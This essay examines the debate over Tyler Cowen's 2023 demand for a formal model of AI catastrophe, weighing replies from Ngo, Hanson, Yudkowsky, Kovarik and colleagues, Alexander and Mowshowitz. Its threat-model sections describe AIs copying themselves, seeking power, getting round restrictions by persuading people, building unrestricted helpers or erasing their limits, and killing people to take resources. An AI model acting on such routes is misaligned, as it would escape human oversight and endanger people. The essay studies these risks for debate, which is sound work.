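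Avoiding catastrophe therefore requires humans to control the copying of AIs. In the small model of ruthless and pleasing AIs, this means holding *s*, the rate at which ruthless AIs copy themselves, at zero.

But people can state conditions exactly in prose, so this argument supports precision more than it supports equations. A model can also include ways to avoid catastrophe that do not exist in reality. If the modeller assumes that an owner can always dismiss an AI, dismissal will always work in the model, and a reader reassured by this has learned only what the modeller assumed.

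### Scientists should hear the case in their own form

Cowen usually dislikes telling other people what to work on, but he made an exception here. If you think the future of the whole world is at stake, he asked, “shouldn’t you be obsessed with working on such a thing”, if only to convince everyone else? He wanted people worried about AI catastrophe to make their case in as many formats as possible, including the ones scientists recognise. He also noted that Alexander and Mowshowitz, on almost any other subject, would cite many refereed models against an opponent.

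Ngo conceded in Marginal Revolution's *From the comments, on AI safety* (2023) that alignment researchers had “generally been remiss in not trying hard enough” to put their arguments into more formal papers. He knew of only one peer-reviewed paper that made the case for AI risk. He had doubts about a formal model because he wanted his own paper to make power-seeking by misaligned AGI a credible scientific hypothesis. He expected most people who found it credible to agree that investigating it should be a priority, whether they put the risk at 10% or 90%.

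Some forum writers came closer to agreeing with Cowen. One observed that intellectual communities often specialise in analysing one type of argument and can't easily engage with others. Philosophers could already read Carlsmith's report and say which premise they denied, and the writer wanted to know whether anyone was producing something similar for economists. Another commenter, under *Tyler Cowen's challenge*, wanted to pay a well-regarded economist to develop models of AI risk, if funding were available.

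Others were less patient. One was sceptical of people who need arguments in a special format, and another called any mathematical modelling at this stage “pretense of knowledge”. A third was surprised that Cowen seemed unaware of existing models. Ajeya Cotra had estimated when AI able to transform the economy would become affordable, basing the computing power it would need on the human brain. Tom Davidson had modelled how quickly AI might take over human work, and David Roodman had modelled runaway economic growth.

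Cowen had asked for a model of how the world ends. The worriers had modelled when powerful AI would come and how fast, but had mostly argued the last step, from powerful AI to catastrophe, in prose. When somebody objected that none of these models ends with AI killing people, defenders of the models reasonably asked whether Cowen's doubt was about AI transforming the entire world, which the models do cover.

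A refereed paper can take years, and someone who expects AGI within five may prefer to spend the time on technical research or on talking to governments. That is a decent excuse for not writing one, but it is weaker for a whole movement than for one person, since a movement can spare a few people to write papers.

### What the missing papers show

Cowen thought a young person should infer something from the missing papers. We can quantify that inference with Bayes' rule, which is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

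Suppose the young person starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If it is high, they think there is a 60% chance of finding no published model, because able and worried people would quite possibly have written one. If it isn't, they put that chance at 90%. In 1,000 such cases, the risk is high in 200, and no model turns up in 120 of those. The risk isn't high in the other 800, and no model turns up in 720 of those. So the risk is high in 120 of the 840 cases without a model, or about 14%.

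If they instead think there is an 85% chance of finding no model even when the claim is true, the same calculation gives 170 cases out of 890, or about 19%, so the lack of papers hardly matters as evidence.

| Starting belief | Chance of no model if the claim is true | Chance of no model if it is false | Belief after finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 90% | 14% |
| 20% | 85% | 90% | 19% |
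| 80% | 60% | 90% | 73% |
| 80% | 85% | 90% | 79% |

The last two rows use Hendrycks's starting estimate. The weaker version of the inference lowers it to 79%, which is coincidentally the figure Cowen jokingly offered him.

The lack of papers counts against the claim only to the extent that there are reasons to expect papers if the claim is true. Cowen had some good reasons to expect them. The movement was influential, it had been making the argument for about twenty years, and its members liked citing models on other subjects. He had also asked for rejected papers, so unfriendly journals could not fully explain the absence of papers.

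Ngo's concession supports Cowen's standard, but it also weakens the inference Cowen drew from the shortage of formal papers. If the field had not been trying hard to write them, we should expect few of them whether or not the risk is high.

Journals and conferences may also have discouraged people. According to The Violet Hour's blog post *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, reviewers liked the paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, but the chair vetoed it as “too speculative”. This report is second-hand and concerns one paper without a formal model, so it is weak evidence of how a paper with one would have been received.

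Economists were best placed to write the models, but they had also barely started. On 26 May 2023, eleven days after the EconTalk episode came out, Chad Jones of Stanford gave a lecture for Markus' Academy (2023) on two models in which a social planner weighs the economic gains from AI against existential risk, and other economists' models followed.

We can also check the numbers by asking what would have happened if Cowen had found a paper. With the 60% figure, he would find a model in 80 of the 200 true cases and 80 of the 800 false ones, so finding a single refereed model should raise the young person's belief from 20% to 50%. I doubt that Cowen or anyone else would have changed their mind that much because one journal accepted one paper. With the 85% figure, belief rises only to 27%, which seems more sensible. So the lack of papers is probably only weak evidence against the claim.

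### Long essays and hidden assumptions

On EconTalk, Cowen complained that people worried about AI write very long pieces online, which stack one argument on another and make readers more anxious. He thought this was bad practice on almost any theory of risk communication. In that passage he cited no research for the claim about anxiety, and a frightening model might alarm people as much as a frightening essay.

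His argument about assumptions is stronger. Suppose an essay makes ten points. If its conclusion needs all ten to be true, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion has only a 35% chance of being true. If the points are instead ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 65%. A modeller has to choose between these two kinds of argument, whereas a reader of a long essay can easily lose track of which one it is making.

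People worried about AI risk disagreed about this. One commenter on Cowen's challenge disliked Carlsmith's report because all its premises have to hold, which did not seem to fit AI risk. The report's assumptions are easy to see even though it is long and mostly prose, so length is not really the problem.

### Hanson asked for tested abstractions in 2008

Cowen's colleague Hanson had made a similar demand of Yudkowsky in late 2008, when they debated self-improving AI on Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with UberTool, an imaginary company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

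The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and led a team that built computer tools partly to build better ones. The team amazed computer professionals with a demonstration in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not take over anything.

Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to use abstractions that other researchers had already tested. An abstraction leaves out some details to highlight others. To work out how hard a hammer hits, for example, we need its length and the mass of its head but not its colour. Hanson thought growth economists had suitable abstractions for self-improving AI, because thousands of researchers had spent decades testing them. He argued that new theories are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on things they know well before applying them to things they don't.

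Yudkowsky answered that the same history can fit several abstractions. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, might depend on the passing of time, on rising investment or on the work of researchers who think at human speed. All three fit the past, but they lead to different predictions once the researchers run on computers. Suppose a doubling takes eighteen months of research. After the first one, the researchers think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half. All later doublings fit within three years of the start.

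Yudkowsky wrote a continuous version of this as d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, in which the rate of progress grows exponentially with the progress already made. The solution, *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), goes to infinity when *t* reaches *C*. He expected the pattern to hold for as long as Moore's Law would otherwise have lasted, but did not expect progress to become infinite.

Hanson had a growth model in which computers do the work of people and productivity rises with practice. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky objected that it included no minds faster than human ones. He asked how many new assumptions a model could have before Hanson called it untested, and whether Hanson applied the rule equally to models whose conclusions he liked. Hanson replied that there was no sharp line, and that people should be less confident in a model the further it strays from what researchers have tested. He also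 accepted that a model could reasonably treat the speed of researchers differently from their number.

This is a sensible standard, but it is hard to enforce when each side judges how far the other has departed from it. A commenter suggested that academics might still want it because it may stop people from picking whichever model gives the most emotionally compelling prediction. The commenter also thought Hanson should explain what goes wrong when someone breaks the rule, instead of repeatedly pointing out that Yudkowsky was breaking it.

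Yudkowsky's equation is relevant to Cowen's claim in 2023 that nobody had produced a single model. The equation was more than fourteen years old by then, and it has explicit assumptions and a conclusion that follows from them. But it describes only research speeding up and does not include any harm to people.

In the comments on another Overcoming Bias post, Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some observers might well not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This matters for Cowen's standard too, because a rule that works for most predictions could still fail for a rare, transformative event like the one Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about.

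### Yudkowsky's answer in 2013

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepted that his side needed more formal work. The title refers to I. J. Good's idea that a machine more intelligent than people could design a still more intelligent one, and so on. Yudkowsky agreed that hardly anyone had tried to formalize this idea. He thought the main question was how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes to itself.

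He compared this to a nuclear reaction, where growth depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If each unit of improvement leads to another 0.9 units, the gains shrink at every step and level off at a total of ten units. If it leads to 1.1 units, the gains keep growing until something else limits them.

His main reason for wanting formality was close to Cowen's. Even if nobody can test a theory, writing it out exactly lets others examine reasoning that would otherwise stay in someone's head. He proposed first turning each side's position into growth curves and stating which historical facts are supposed to rule out which curves, then putting all the positions into a common format, and finally working out what we should believe overall. He also warned that macroeconomists have plenty of formal models and still find it hard to tell which are even roughly right.

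When Yudkowsky announced the report on LessWrong, he hoped that economists or “economically literate modelers” would take up the problem. One of the people Cowen had in mind had therefore asked economists for help with a model ten years before Cowen's request. The report mostly sets out the problem and argues informally about evidence such as the growth of the human brain. It also leaves out much of what Cowen wanted to see, because Yudkowsky thought very fast improvement in AI could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals.

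An explicit model of the returns to self-improvement was still lacking in 2023, when a commenter on *Tyler Cowen's challenge* offered $300 for one. The commenter gave two examples to show why the shape of the returns curve matters. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, can also be run on itself repeatedly, but nothing dramatic happens even though each version is slightly better at improving the next.

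## The view that the request was a category mistake

The commenter who offered $300 wanted a model of how an AI's abilities grow. A typical economic model starts later, with agents whose abilities and goals the modeller has already chosen, and shows what they will do to one another. Some people therefore thought Cowen had asked for the wrong kind of thing, which philosophers call a category mistake. Gilbert Ryle's example was a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

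People who disagree about existential risk from AI disagree mostly about what AI systems will be able to do and what goals they will have. An economic model usually takes both as inputs rather than deriving them. Two people could therefore accept every step of the model and still disagree about the risk as much as before.

Hendrycks and Cowen could both accept, for example, that an owner who puts an AI in charge of a small business must catch theft at least 68% of the time. They could then argue about whether anyone could catch a very capable AI that often.

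Cowen's own sketch on Marginal Revolution has the same gap. He supposed that AIs are risk-neutral but added “(are they?)”, and nothing in contract theory shows whether they are.

He did treat one AI trait, ruthlessness, as something to explain, by asking how much of it people would want to put into the agents that work for them. This makes an AI's character depend on what its customers order, which economists can model. But the people he was criticising doubted that developers could deliver what customers ordered, and whether they can is a question about machine learning.

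Modellers can also try to derive an AI's abilities. In the comments on *Tyler Cowen's challenge*, the commenter with the $300 suggested working out which patterns of returns would let an AI become many times more capable in a short time, first on fixed hardware and then if it could buy more hardware or invest in better chip factories. The modeller would then compare those patterns with the measured rates at which AI systems improve as they get more computing power. The last check the commenter suggested was whether the model implies that a self-improving AI should have destroyed humanity in 1982.

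For example, suppose an AI's capability *C* starts at 1 and has an annual growth rate of 0.1 × *C*^*r*. If *r* is 0, growth stays at 10% a year and a thousandfold gain takes 69 years. If *r* is 0.5, each gain speeds up the next and the same thousandfold gain takes 19 years. If *r* is −0.5, each gain makes the next one harder and it takes about 612 years.

Capability is now a result of the model, but *r* is a new parameter that is taken as given. This is still progress, because the history of computing provides evidence about *r*, and the 1982 check rules out values that would have produced a runaway AI by then. The objection is therefore too strong for capabilities. An equivalent curve for goals is much harder to imagine.

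### Ngo wanted a credible hypothesis first

Ngo, in his comment on Marginal Revolution, had a different reason to doubt that a formal model would “shed much light”. If scientists who find the hypothesis credible would investigate it as readily at a probability of 10% as at 90%, a model that moved their estimate from one to the other would not change what they did next.

This is reasonable when the decision is about research. Suppose a government would pay for research into anything with more than a 1% chance of killing everyone. It would fund the research whether the risk was 10% or 90%, so it doesn't need a model to tell those apart, but it badly needs evidence that can tell 10% from zero. That evidence has to come largely from the behaviour of AI systems, which researchers have studied much more closely since 2023.

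Ngo's argument is weaker for decisions that require a large sacrifice. A long halt to AI development might be justified if the risk of catastrophe were 90% but not if it were 10%, and Cowen complained on EconTalk that people worried about AI were too ready to give up freedom.

A model can also make a hypothesis credible. It is hard to believe that mild preferences about neighbors could sharply divide a city until one has seen Schelling's demonstration with coins on a board, which works as a thought experiment without predicting anything about a particular city. Someone might have built a similar demonstration for power-seeking AI. Ngo's doubt is therefore strongest against models that would only refine a probability.

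### Ground sloths and the pretence of knowledge

In the comparison with chimpanzees and ground sloths, an observer ten million years ago would have lacked a value for *h*, the fraction of sloths killed each year, and, more basically, any reason to include hunters in the model. Data would have misled the observer further, because apes had killed no ground sloths by then, and anyone who calibrated *h* would have set it to zero. A model based on body weight would also have made the apes look harmless, because the danger depended on weapons that nobody had made yet.

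Most ground sloths had died out by about 10,000 years ago, after people reached the Americas. Even with hindsight, scientists disagree about how much of this was due to hunting.

But the analogy is based on the one lineage that did become dangerous. The same observer could have told similar stories about the ancestors of elephants, crows and dolphins, and those would have been wrong. So the analogy shows that a danger can be real when nobody can model it usefully, but it gives no reason to think that AI is such a danger. We would also need a reason to single out AI, such as the fact that companies are deliberately trying to build systems that match or exceed human abilities.

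A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Tyler Cowen's challenge* called any mathematical modelling at that stage pure "pretense of knowledge". The commenter said nobody knew which technological paths AI would open, whether any of them led to AGI, or what preferences an AGI would start with and how they would change. The commenter thought that putting almost no knowledge into mathematical form was "even worse than nothing", and that people should explore the technology and make researchers alert to its risks.

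The phrase "the pretence of knowledge" comes from the title of the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1974 Nobel lecture. Hayek argued that economists had imitated physics without noticing that physicists can usually measure the things their theories treat as important. Economic outcomes depend on a huge number of facts about particular people and their plans, and no observer can collect them all. Economists had therefore drifted into treating only the things they could measure as important.

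Hayek's main example was unemployment. Economists had figures for total spending and total employment, saw that the two moved together, and advised governments to create jobs by keeping spending high. Hayek thought unemployment arose mainly because wages and prices in particular trades were out of line with supply and demand. Nobody had the figures to prove this, so economists gave it little attention. He blamed the policy of keeping spending high for the inflation of the time.

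Hayek, though, valued algebra because it can describe the general pattern of events when we don't know the numbers. He objected to the belief that economists could then fill the numbers in. So he would probably have agreed with the commenter about calibration, and might have agreed that the argument over whether the chance of doom is 1%, 10% or 99% is sterile. But the commenter went further than Hayek by objecting to “any mathematical modelling”. In the small model of ruthless and pleasing AIs, the ruthless ones take over only if *s* is above a certain threshold. That is a pattern in Hayek's sense, and we can state it without knowing *s*.

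### A rocket aimed at the Moon

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) make the most careful version of the objection in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They ask which formal models could be informative about the hypothesis that nearly any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They call this hypothesis Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

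They take no position on whether this is true, and they focus on a weak form of it, in which extinction only has to follow as optimisation increases without limit. Someone who thinks no AI will ever optimise that strongly can accept the weak form without worrying about AI.

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with an imaginary argument about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob thinks it will miss because it is aimed at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. They agree to settle the matter with a formal model. An accurate model might need calculus, which neither of them understands and their world may not have invented yet.

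An inaccurate model is good enough as long as it includes what Bob's argument depends on. It has to represent the directions of the rocket and the Moon, the Moon's movement, and the length of the flight. A model in which the Moon stands still is easy to solve but useless, because Bob's whole point is that it moves. Leaving out the Moon's diameter would also make the model fail, though less obviously.

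The Moon moves at about one kilometre a second, so it travels about 260,000 kilometres during a three-day flight. If the model treats the Moon as a point, even an extremely fast rocket misses, because the Moon will always have moved a little. But the Moon has a radius of about 1,700 kilometres, so a rocket aimed at its centre still hits if it arrives within about half an hour. That would take a speed of more than 200 kilometres a second, far beyond any rocket Alice could build. The model ignores gravity and is wrong in many other ways, but it is good enough to show that Bob's argument works.

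### The conditions for an informative model

Kovarik and colleagues then do the same for an argument that AI would cause extinction. Its first premise is that any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because ideas like "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An AI with an imperfect goal has reason to take the world apart, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Doing this to the extreme would kill people, because they depend on their bodies and their environment. The last premise is that restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful AI.

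They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper without those orders, or rub out the chalk. It could also discover something its makers never thought of, such as a way to manipulate humans as reliably as people now trick software.

Each step gives them a condition that a model must meet if it is to help anyone judge the argument.

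| What the model needs | Why the argument requires it | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas such as “human” and “harm” are not basic elements of the model | People can't specify their values perfectly | An AI with two actions labelled “help” and “harm” |
| The AI can change or dismantle almost anything | An imperfect goal gives it reason to do so | A virtual conference centre full of objects that do nothing |
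| Some outcome represents human extinction | Enough disruption kills everyone | A boat-racing game in which the boat can crash |
| The AI has at least one way round restrictions | Restrictions fail against a powerful AI | A model of the Earth inside the game Minecraft |

A model can meet the last condition in four ways, which match the robot's four ways out of the circle. It can contain other agents who respond flexibly to what the AI does. It can let the AI copy itself. It can make any restriction part of the world, where the AI can tamper with it. Or it can include a process that the AI's designer doesn't know about.

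They also require that the modeller at least tried to represent the real thing accurately. By that standard, chess is not a good model of a war between two medieval kingdoms.

The last condition is that experts can solve the model, meaning they can find a nearly optimal strategy for the AI and prove that it is nearly optimal. Experts can do this for toy problems and some forms of poker, but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions.

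Every condition makes a model harder to solve. A model with two labelled actions takes a minute to analyse, but the modeller has already decided which action is harmful, so the model can't show whether an AI would do harm by accident. To let harm arise by accident, the modeller has to represent people as collections of parts that an AI might rearrange for some unrelated reason, and then track every possible arrangement. A model that meets every condition may therefore be too complicated for anyone to prove anything about. None of the environments that Kovarik and colleagues use to compare the conditions is simple enough for experts to solve.

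Researchers could run experiments in a complicated environment instead of proving theorems about it. But the paper warns that an informative experiment might require increasingly powerful AI, which would add to the danger if the danger is real. It concludes that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether AI will cause extinction.

They are right to state this cautiously. They have not proved that a solvable model is impossible, and they infer the difficulty from how much each condition seems to add to it. Scientists have often found simple ways to treat complicated systems. Their argument also covers only one route to extinction, an AI agent with the wrong goals, although they expect similar trouble with others.

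### A model can check an argument without forecasting

One reply to all these objections is that people also use models to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which requires no forecast. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post answering Cowen's challenge, shows how this works and how little it may achieve.

The post starts from a textbook market in which consumers trade goods they already own, at prices that balance supply and demand. In the post's version, one consumer is a superintelligent AI that can kill the others and take their goods before trading begins. For the AI, killing the others is always at least as good as trading, and it is indifferent only if trading would have given it everything it wanted.

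The author admits that this “feels almost like cheating”, and that nobody can learn from the model whether a real AI could kill everyone. The model also fails the first condition that Kovarik and colleagues set, since the modeller gives the AI killing as a ready-made action. The author wanted to make sceptics say where they disagree. They might think that AI won't be able to kill everyone, that developers will choose safe goals, or that AI systems won't pursue goals in this way. These are disagreements about capabilities and goals, which is roughly where the category-mistake objection started.

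But it can also raise a question that neither side had asked. The market in the post has no production, and one reader suggested adding it, because an AI might do better by keeping productive people alive. Suppose some land yields 8 units a year when people farm it, and the AI gets 3 of those through trade. The AI would do better to leave the people alone if it could get only 2 units by farming the land itself, but to take the land if it could get 10. So an AI that can kill everyone and cares nothing for them won't necessarily do it. Its choice also depends on how productive people are compared with the AI, and we learn this without forecasting anything.

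This reply refutes the claim that all modelling is a pretence of knowledge, but not the ground-sloth objection, because checking a model's logic won't reveal that somebody has left out weapons. It answers Ngo's doubt only in part. The land example would not have convinced a machine-learning researcher that AI systems are likely to seek power, but it might help someone who already took the idea seriously see what else has to be true.

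Kovarik and colleagues can accept most of the reply. They allow that researchers might split the problem into independent parts and study each with a manageable model. As an example, they cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who in 2020 formalised the idea that an AI can do catastrophic damage when its goal leaves out some of what people care about. If an AI has ten units of a resource to divide between food and clean air, and its goal includes only food, it will put all ten into food, which is a disaster for people who need both.

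That model covers the step from an imperfect goal to harm, and assumes that the AI controls the resource. Other researchers could study whether people could take the resource back. Combining the parts is difficult, because the ways an AI could get round a restriction may depend on its goals and on what it can take apart. If the parts aren't independent, good models of each may still leave the overall question unanswered.

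### Confident probabilities need support too

Cowen could also reply that if we cannot learn anything about the end of the world from a model, it is hard to see what could justify a probability of 80%.

In a comment that appears in *All of Joe Brenton's Comments + Replies*, Samuel Dylan Martin argued that nobody would use a mathematical model to estimate the chance that the United States and China go to war over Taiwan. They would run war games and ask experts, or perhaps forecasters with good records, and would do much the same for nuclear war. For AI, he proposed explicit models for the technical questions and expert judgement for the social and political ones.

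That seems a sensible division of labour, and it shows that a probability can be reasonable without a complete model. But experts on war can study past wars, and we can check how forecasters did on earlier political questions. We have no comparable record for human extinction caused by AI. Expert judgement can support taking the risk seriously, but it is a weak basis for being sure that catastrophe will happen.

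The same applies to people who are confident that the risk is tiny. In the spring of 2023 Cowen himself argued that nobody could know how AI would turn out. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accused him of concluding from this that things would be fine, which doesn't follow. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% because it is unpredictable has no better support than someone who puts it at 80%.

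Cowen thought the future of AI was deeply uncertain, so he is unlikely to have expected an accurate model of it to exist. This also makes it less likely that he was confused about what a model can do. He may have asked for one because other people were talking as if they could predict the future of AI.

Cowen's reversal of the objection doesn't affect Kovarik and colleagues, who never claimed that extinction was likely, or the commenter who quoted Hayek, who had already dismissed the argument over percentages. Ngo's argument requires only a credible hypothesis, and 10% is enough for that. The comparison with ground sloths still illustrates that a danger may be real without a model, but it can't support a high probability, since the observer in the story had no grounds for one either. People who put the probability at 80%, but say the subject can't be modelled when asked for their model, are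 in a much weaker position.

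## The view that the request shifted the burden of proof

People who are sure of catastrophe without a model are on weak ground, but so is anyone who is sure of safety without one. In the spring of 2023 nobody could point to a refereed formal model showing that humans would stay in control of machines more capable than themselves. A critic could therefore say that Cowen's request put the burden of proof on one side only. (The burden of proof is the duty to supply the argument or evidence without which the other side's view stands.)

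The charge is most convincing when we read Cowen's statements together. In March he published an essay on Marginal Revolution concluding that society should "take the plunge" with AI. In April he asked for a model of the danger and found none. In May he told EconTalk's listeners that no such model existed and that the worriers were too ready to give up freedom. He seems to mean that we should carry on until somebody produces a model of disaster. But if the lack of a model counts against the claim that AI will be disastrous, it should also count against the claim that AI will be fine. The decision then depends on which course is the default, and Cowen had chosen to proceed without a model to support that choice.

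The April post does not make this claim on its own. It recommends no policy, and on Marginal Revolution Cowen described his question about the missing papers as a kind of preparation for reading the literature. People can ask for a better argument without claiming to have won in the meantime. The policy conclusion comes mainly from the March essay, which Alexander and Mowshowitz both answered. Neither reply mentions a formal model, because Cowen had not yet asked for one.

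### Alexander's "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy"

Cowen argued in the essay that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era foresaw the effects, and that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He said existential risk from AI was a "distant possibility", as was every other specific future one might imagine.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, the inference that because we can't predict anything about the situation, it will be fine. He said people had reasoned the same way about when powerful AI would arrive, even though not knowing when something will happen doesn't rule out its happening soon. He then suggested three candidates for what Cowen's best argument might be.

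The first argument is that things very rarely kill humanity, so we should assume a very low risk without a strong reason not to. Alexander asked readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody knows how often such ships kill everyone, because none has come before. For AI, one could count about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which wiped us out, and get a risk of roughly zero. Or one could count about a dozen times that a species gave rise to a more intelligent one, say that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, and get roughly 100%. Alexander said Cowen had not given the argument needed to choose between these comparisons.

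The second candidate is that extinction has about a 1% chance because it is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures. That would follow only if the futures were equally probable, and nothing makes them so. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or long dead, and anyone could make an attack seem even less likely by thinking of more possibilities.

The third, that we should treat anything unproven as having no chance of being true, comes closest to the April request. When the new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan, Alexander wrote, doctors looked for studies of whether it spread between people, found none, and told the public there was no evidence that it did. There was also no evidence that it didn't. The charge against Cowen is the same, with a missing model in place of the missing study. It doesn't fit him perfectly, because he never put the risk at zero. In the March essay he supported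 work on alignment and said he had funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

Alexander's rule was that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific case. This has the same flaw as the list of a hundred futures. If we ask whether AI will kill everyone or not, the rule gives 50%. If we ask whether it will kill everyone, ruin civilisation, change little or make us all rich, and give each outcome equal probability, extinction gets 25%. Alexander didn't follow the rule himself. He put the chance of extinction at 33% after thinking about it a lot, so by his own standard he needed a specific case for that number too.

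His complaint that Cowen gave no number is harder to answer. "Distant" could mean 1%, or the 5–10% that Alexander thought a survey suggested for the median AI researcher, or even 33%. These figures could lead to quite different policies.

### Mowshowitz on what uncertainty implies

Mowshowitz answered the essay paragraph by paragraph. He usually agrees with Cowen about technology. He wants more growth and less regulation, and he thought the direct risks of GPT-4 were acceptable. But he doesn't regard an AI much more intelligent than people as just another tool. If something is smarter and faster than people, can copy itself and pursues goals, he expects it to take control of the future, and he thinks most goals it might have would leave little that humans value.

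He thought this prediction would hold even if the details were very uncertain. Someone early in the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that the people who mastered industry would dominate those who didn't, without knowing which machines they would build. He also saw Cowen's agnosticism as a reason for concern. If we really know nothing about the future, we should notice that most possible arrangements of matter contain nothing we care about.

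That last step works only if the future is something like a random draw from everything possible. People are trying to steer the future through what developers train, what customers buy and what governments allow. Mowshowitz believes this steering will probably fail against a much more intelligent AI, but that is the claim Cowen wanted someone to demonstrate. His reply shows that uncertainty is no reason for comfort, but he too has to prove his claim that steering will probably fail.

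Mowshowitz also addressed Cowen's argument, which Alexander had skipped, that standing still was not an option. Cowen thought the long calm that most living Americans had known was ending anyway, and that if the United States waited, it might have to deal with a Chinese AI instead. He expected readers to ask whether they should board a plane if they had no idea whether it could land. Mowshowitz said he would stay off it, and that if everybody had to board some plane eventually, he would first work on airplane safety.

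Mowshowitz gave an example, using numbers he did not endorse, in which humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds AGI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it. Building it first might then be the right choice, but the risk would still be 50%, and we should say so. Cowen's essay mixes the question of whether a lack of alternatives justifies the risk with the question of how large the risk is, which is partly why it was so easy to read as a claim that AI would be fine.

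### The models that critics said already existed

Some readers of the EconTalk passages replied that people worried about AI had already met part of the burden of proof. One reader named Hanson's earlier models of automation in addition to the work of Cotra, Davidson and Roodman, and asked what Cowen wanted that was different in kind.

When others objected that none of these ends with AI killing people, the same reader answered that economists' growth models leave that out because it is a separate subject, and that other models cover it. The simplest is from game theory. If an agent that maximizes whatever it wants has very advanced technology and a goal that conflicts with ours, its best strategy is to get rid of us. The reader also mentioned Carlsmith's six steps and a similar argument associated with the philosopher David Chalmers. Someone else suggested a model of when to spend money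 on AI safety, which they thought Cowen would probably like but wouldn't know how to find.

Another model, MTAIR, breaks the route to catastrophe into causal steps: somebody develops a powerful AI, it is misaligned, it does damage once people deploy it, and nobody can undo the damage. Each step has a probability given the one before, and some of these probabilities can come from more detailed models. Brenton thought MTAIR might get Cowen to agree that a model existed.

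A commenter predicted that it wouldn't, and that Cowen would say "misaligned AI can cause catastrophes" was the vague part he wanted someone to model. He would want a model that included the AI companies, the AIs and perhaps regulators and hackers, and showed how each responds to its incentives. The commenter added that economists distinguish a model from a survey of experts. This reading fits Cowen's post to Hendrycks well, but if it is right, Cowen could have been much clearer on EconTalk, where he said only that nobody had done a single model.

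People worried about AI catastrophe had more models to show than Cowen acknowledged, but those models were least developed where he asked for most. The growth models stop before the catastrophe. The game-theory model reaches it in one step, because the modeller assumes from the start that the agent has a conflicting goal and the power to act on it.

### What precaution costs

Cowen could accept that nobody has modelled safety and still think that people worried about AI should make their case first. Restricting AI means governments telling people what they may build and use. On a common liberal view, whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom must justify doing so. Cowen did not state this as a rule, but it would explain why he combined the request for a better case with the complaint about freedom.

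In early 2024, Cowen said more about the state in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel said that people who discuss alignment seem to assume they can hand AI to a government that will do what they expect, and Cowen said this worried him too. He called himself fairly patriotic, but said the American government has a long history of killing and enslaving people, and that what matters over a long period may be how it behaves at its worst. He added that power corrupts, so leading in AI could make that government worse. He also expected it to do little until an incident made headlines, and then to overreact.

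The same liberal principle can work against AI companies. If a firm wants to store explosives next to a housing estate, most people would expect the firm to show that this is safe, since the neighbours didn't choose the danger. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone sees AI developers the same way. Who bears the burden of proof therefore depends partly on whether building AI counts as an ordinary freedom or as imposing a risk on others, and the two sides disagree about this.

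Precaution also comes in degrees. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, compared the choice over AI with the one over COVID, and rejected both an indefinite halt to AI development and unrestricted development. He proposed a crash programme of alignment research, modelled on the American effort to speed up vaccines, while AI companies regulated themselves and independent groups monitored their systems. This would restrict freedom far less than a halt, so its supporters should need less evidence.

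### How likely a catastrophe has to be

We can put numbers on this. Suppose a precaution costs 5, counting lost growth and lost freedom, and a catastrophe would cost 1,000. The precaution removes a tenth of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe without it is *p*, the precaution saves on average

0.1 × *p* × 1,000 = 100*p*.

The precaution is worth taking when the expected loss it prevents, 100*p*, exceeds its cost of 5, so *p* must be above 5%. It prevents an expected loss of 33 at Alexander's 33%, but only 1 at a probability of 1%. The 5–10% that he attributed to the median researcher begins at the threshold.

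Other numbers move the threshold a long way:

| Cost of the precaution | Share of the risk it removes | Loss in a catastrophe | It pays if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | a tenth | 1,000 | 5% |
| 5 | a half | 1,000 | 1% |
| 50 | a tenth | 1,000 | 50% |
| 5 | a tenth | 10,000 | 0.5% |

It makes little sense to ask who has the burden of proof on AI risk in general, because the proof required depends on the cost of the proposed policy. Someone who proposes cheap monitoring can justify it with a modest probability of catastrophe, while someone who wants a long and expensive halt may have to show that catastrophe is more likely than not.

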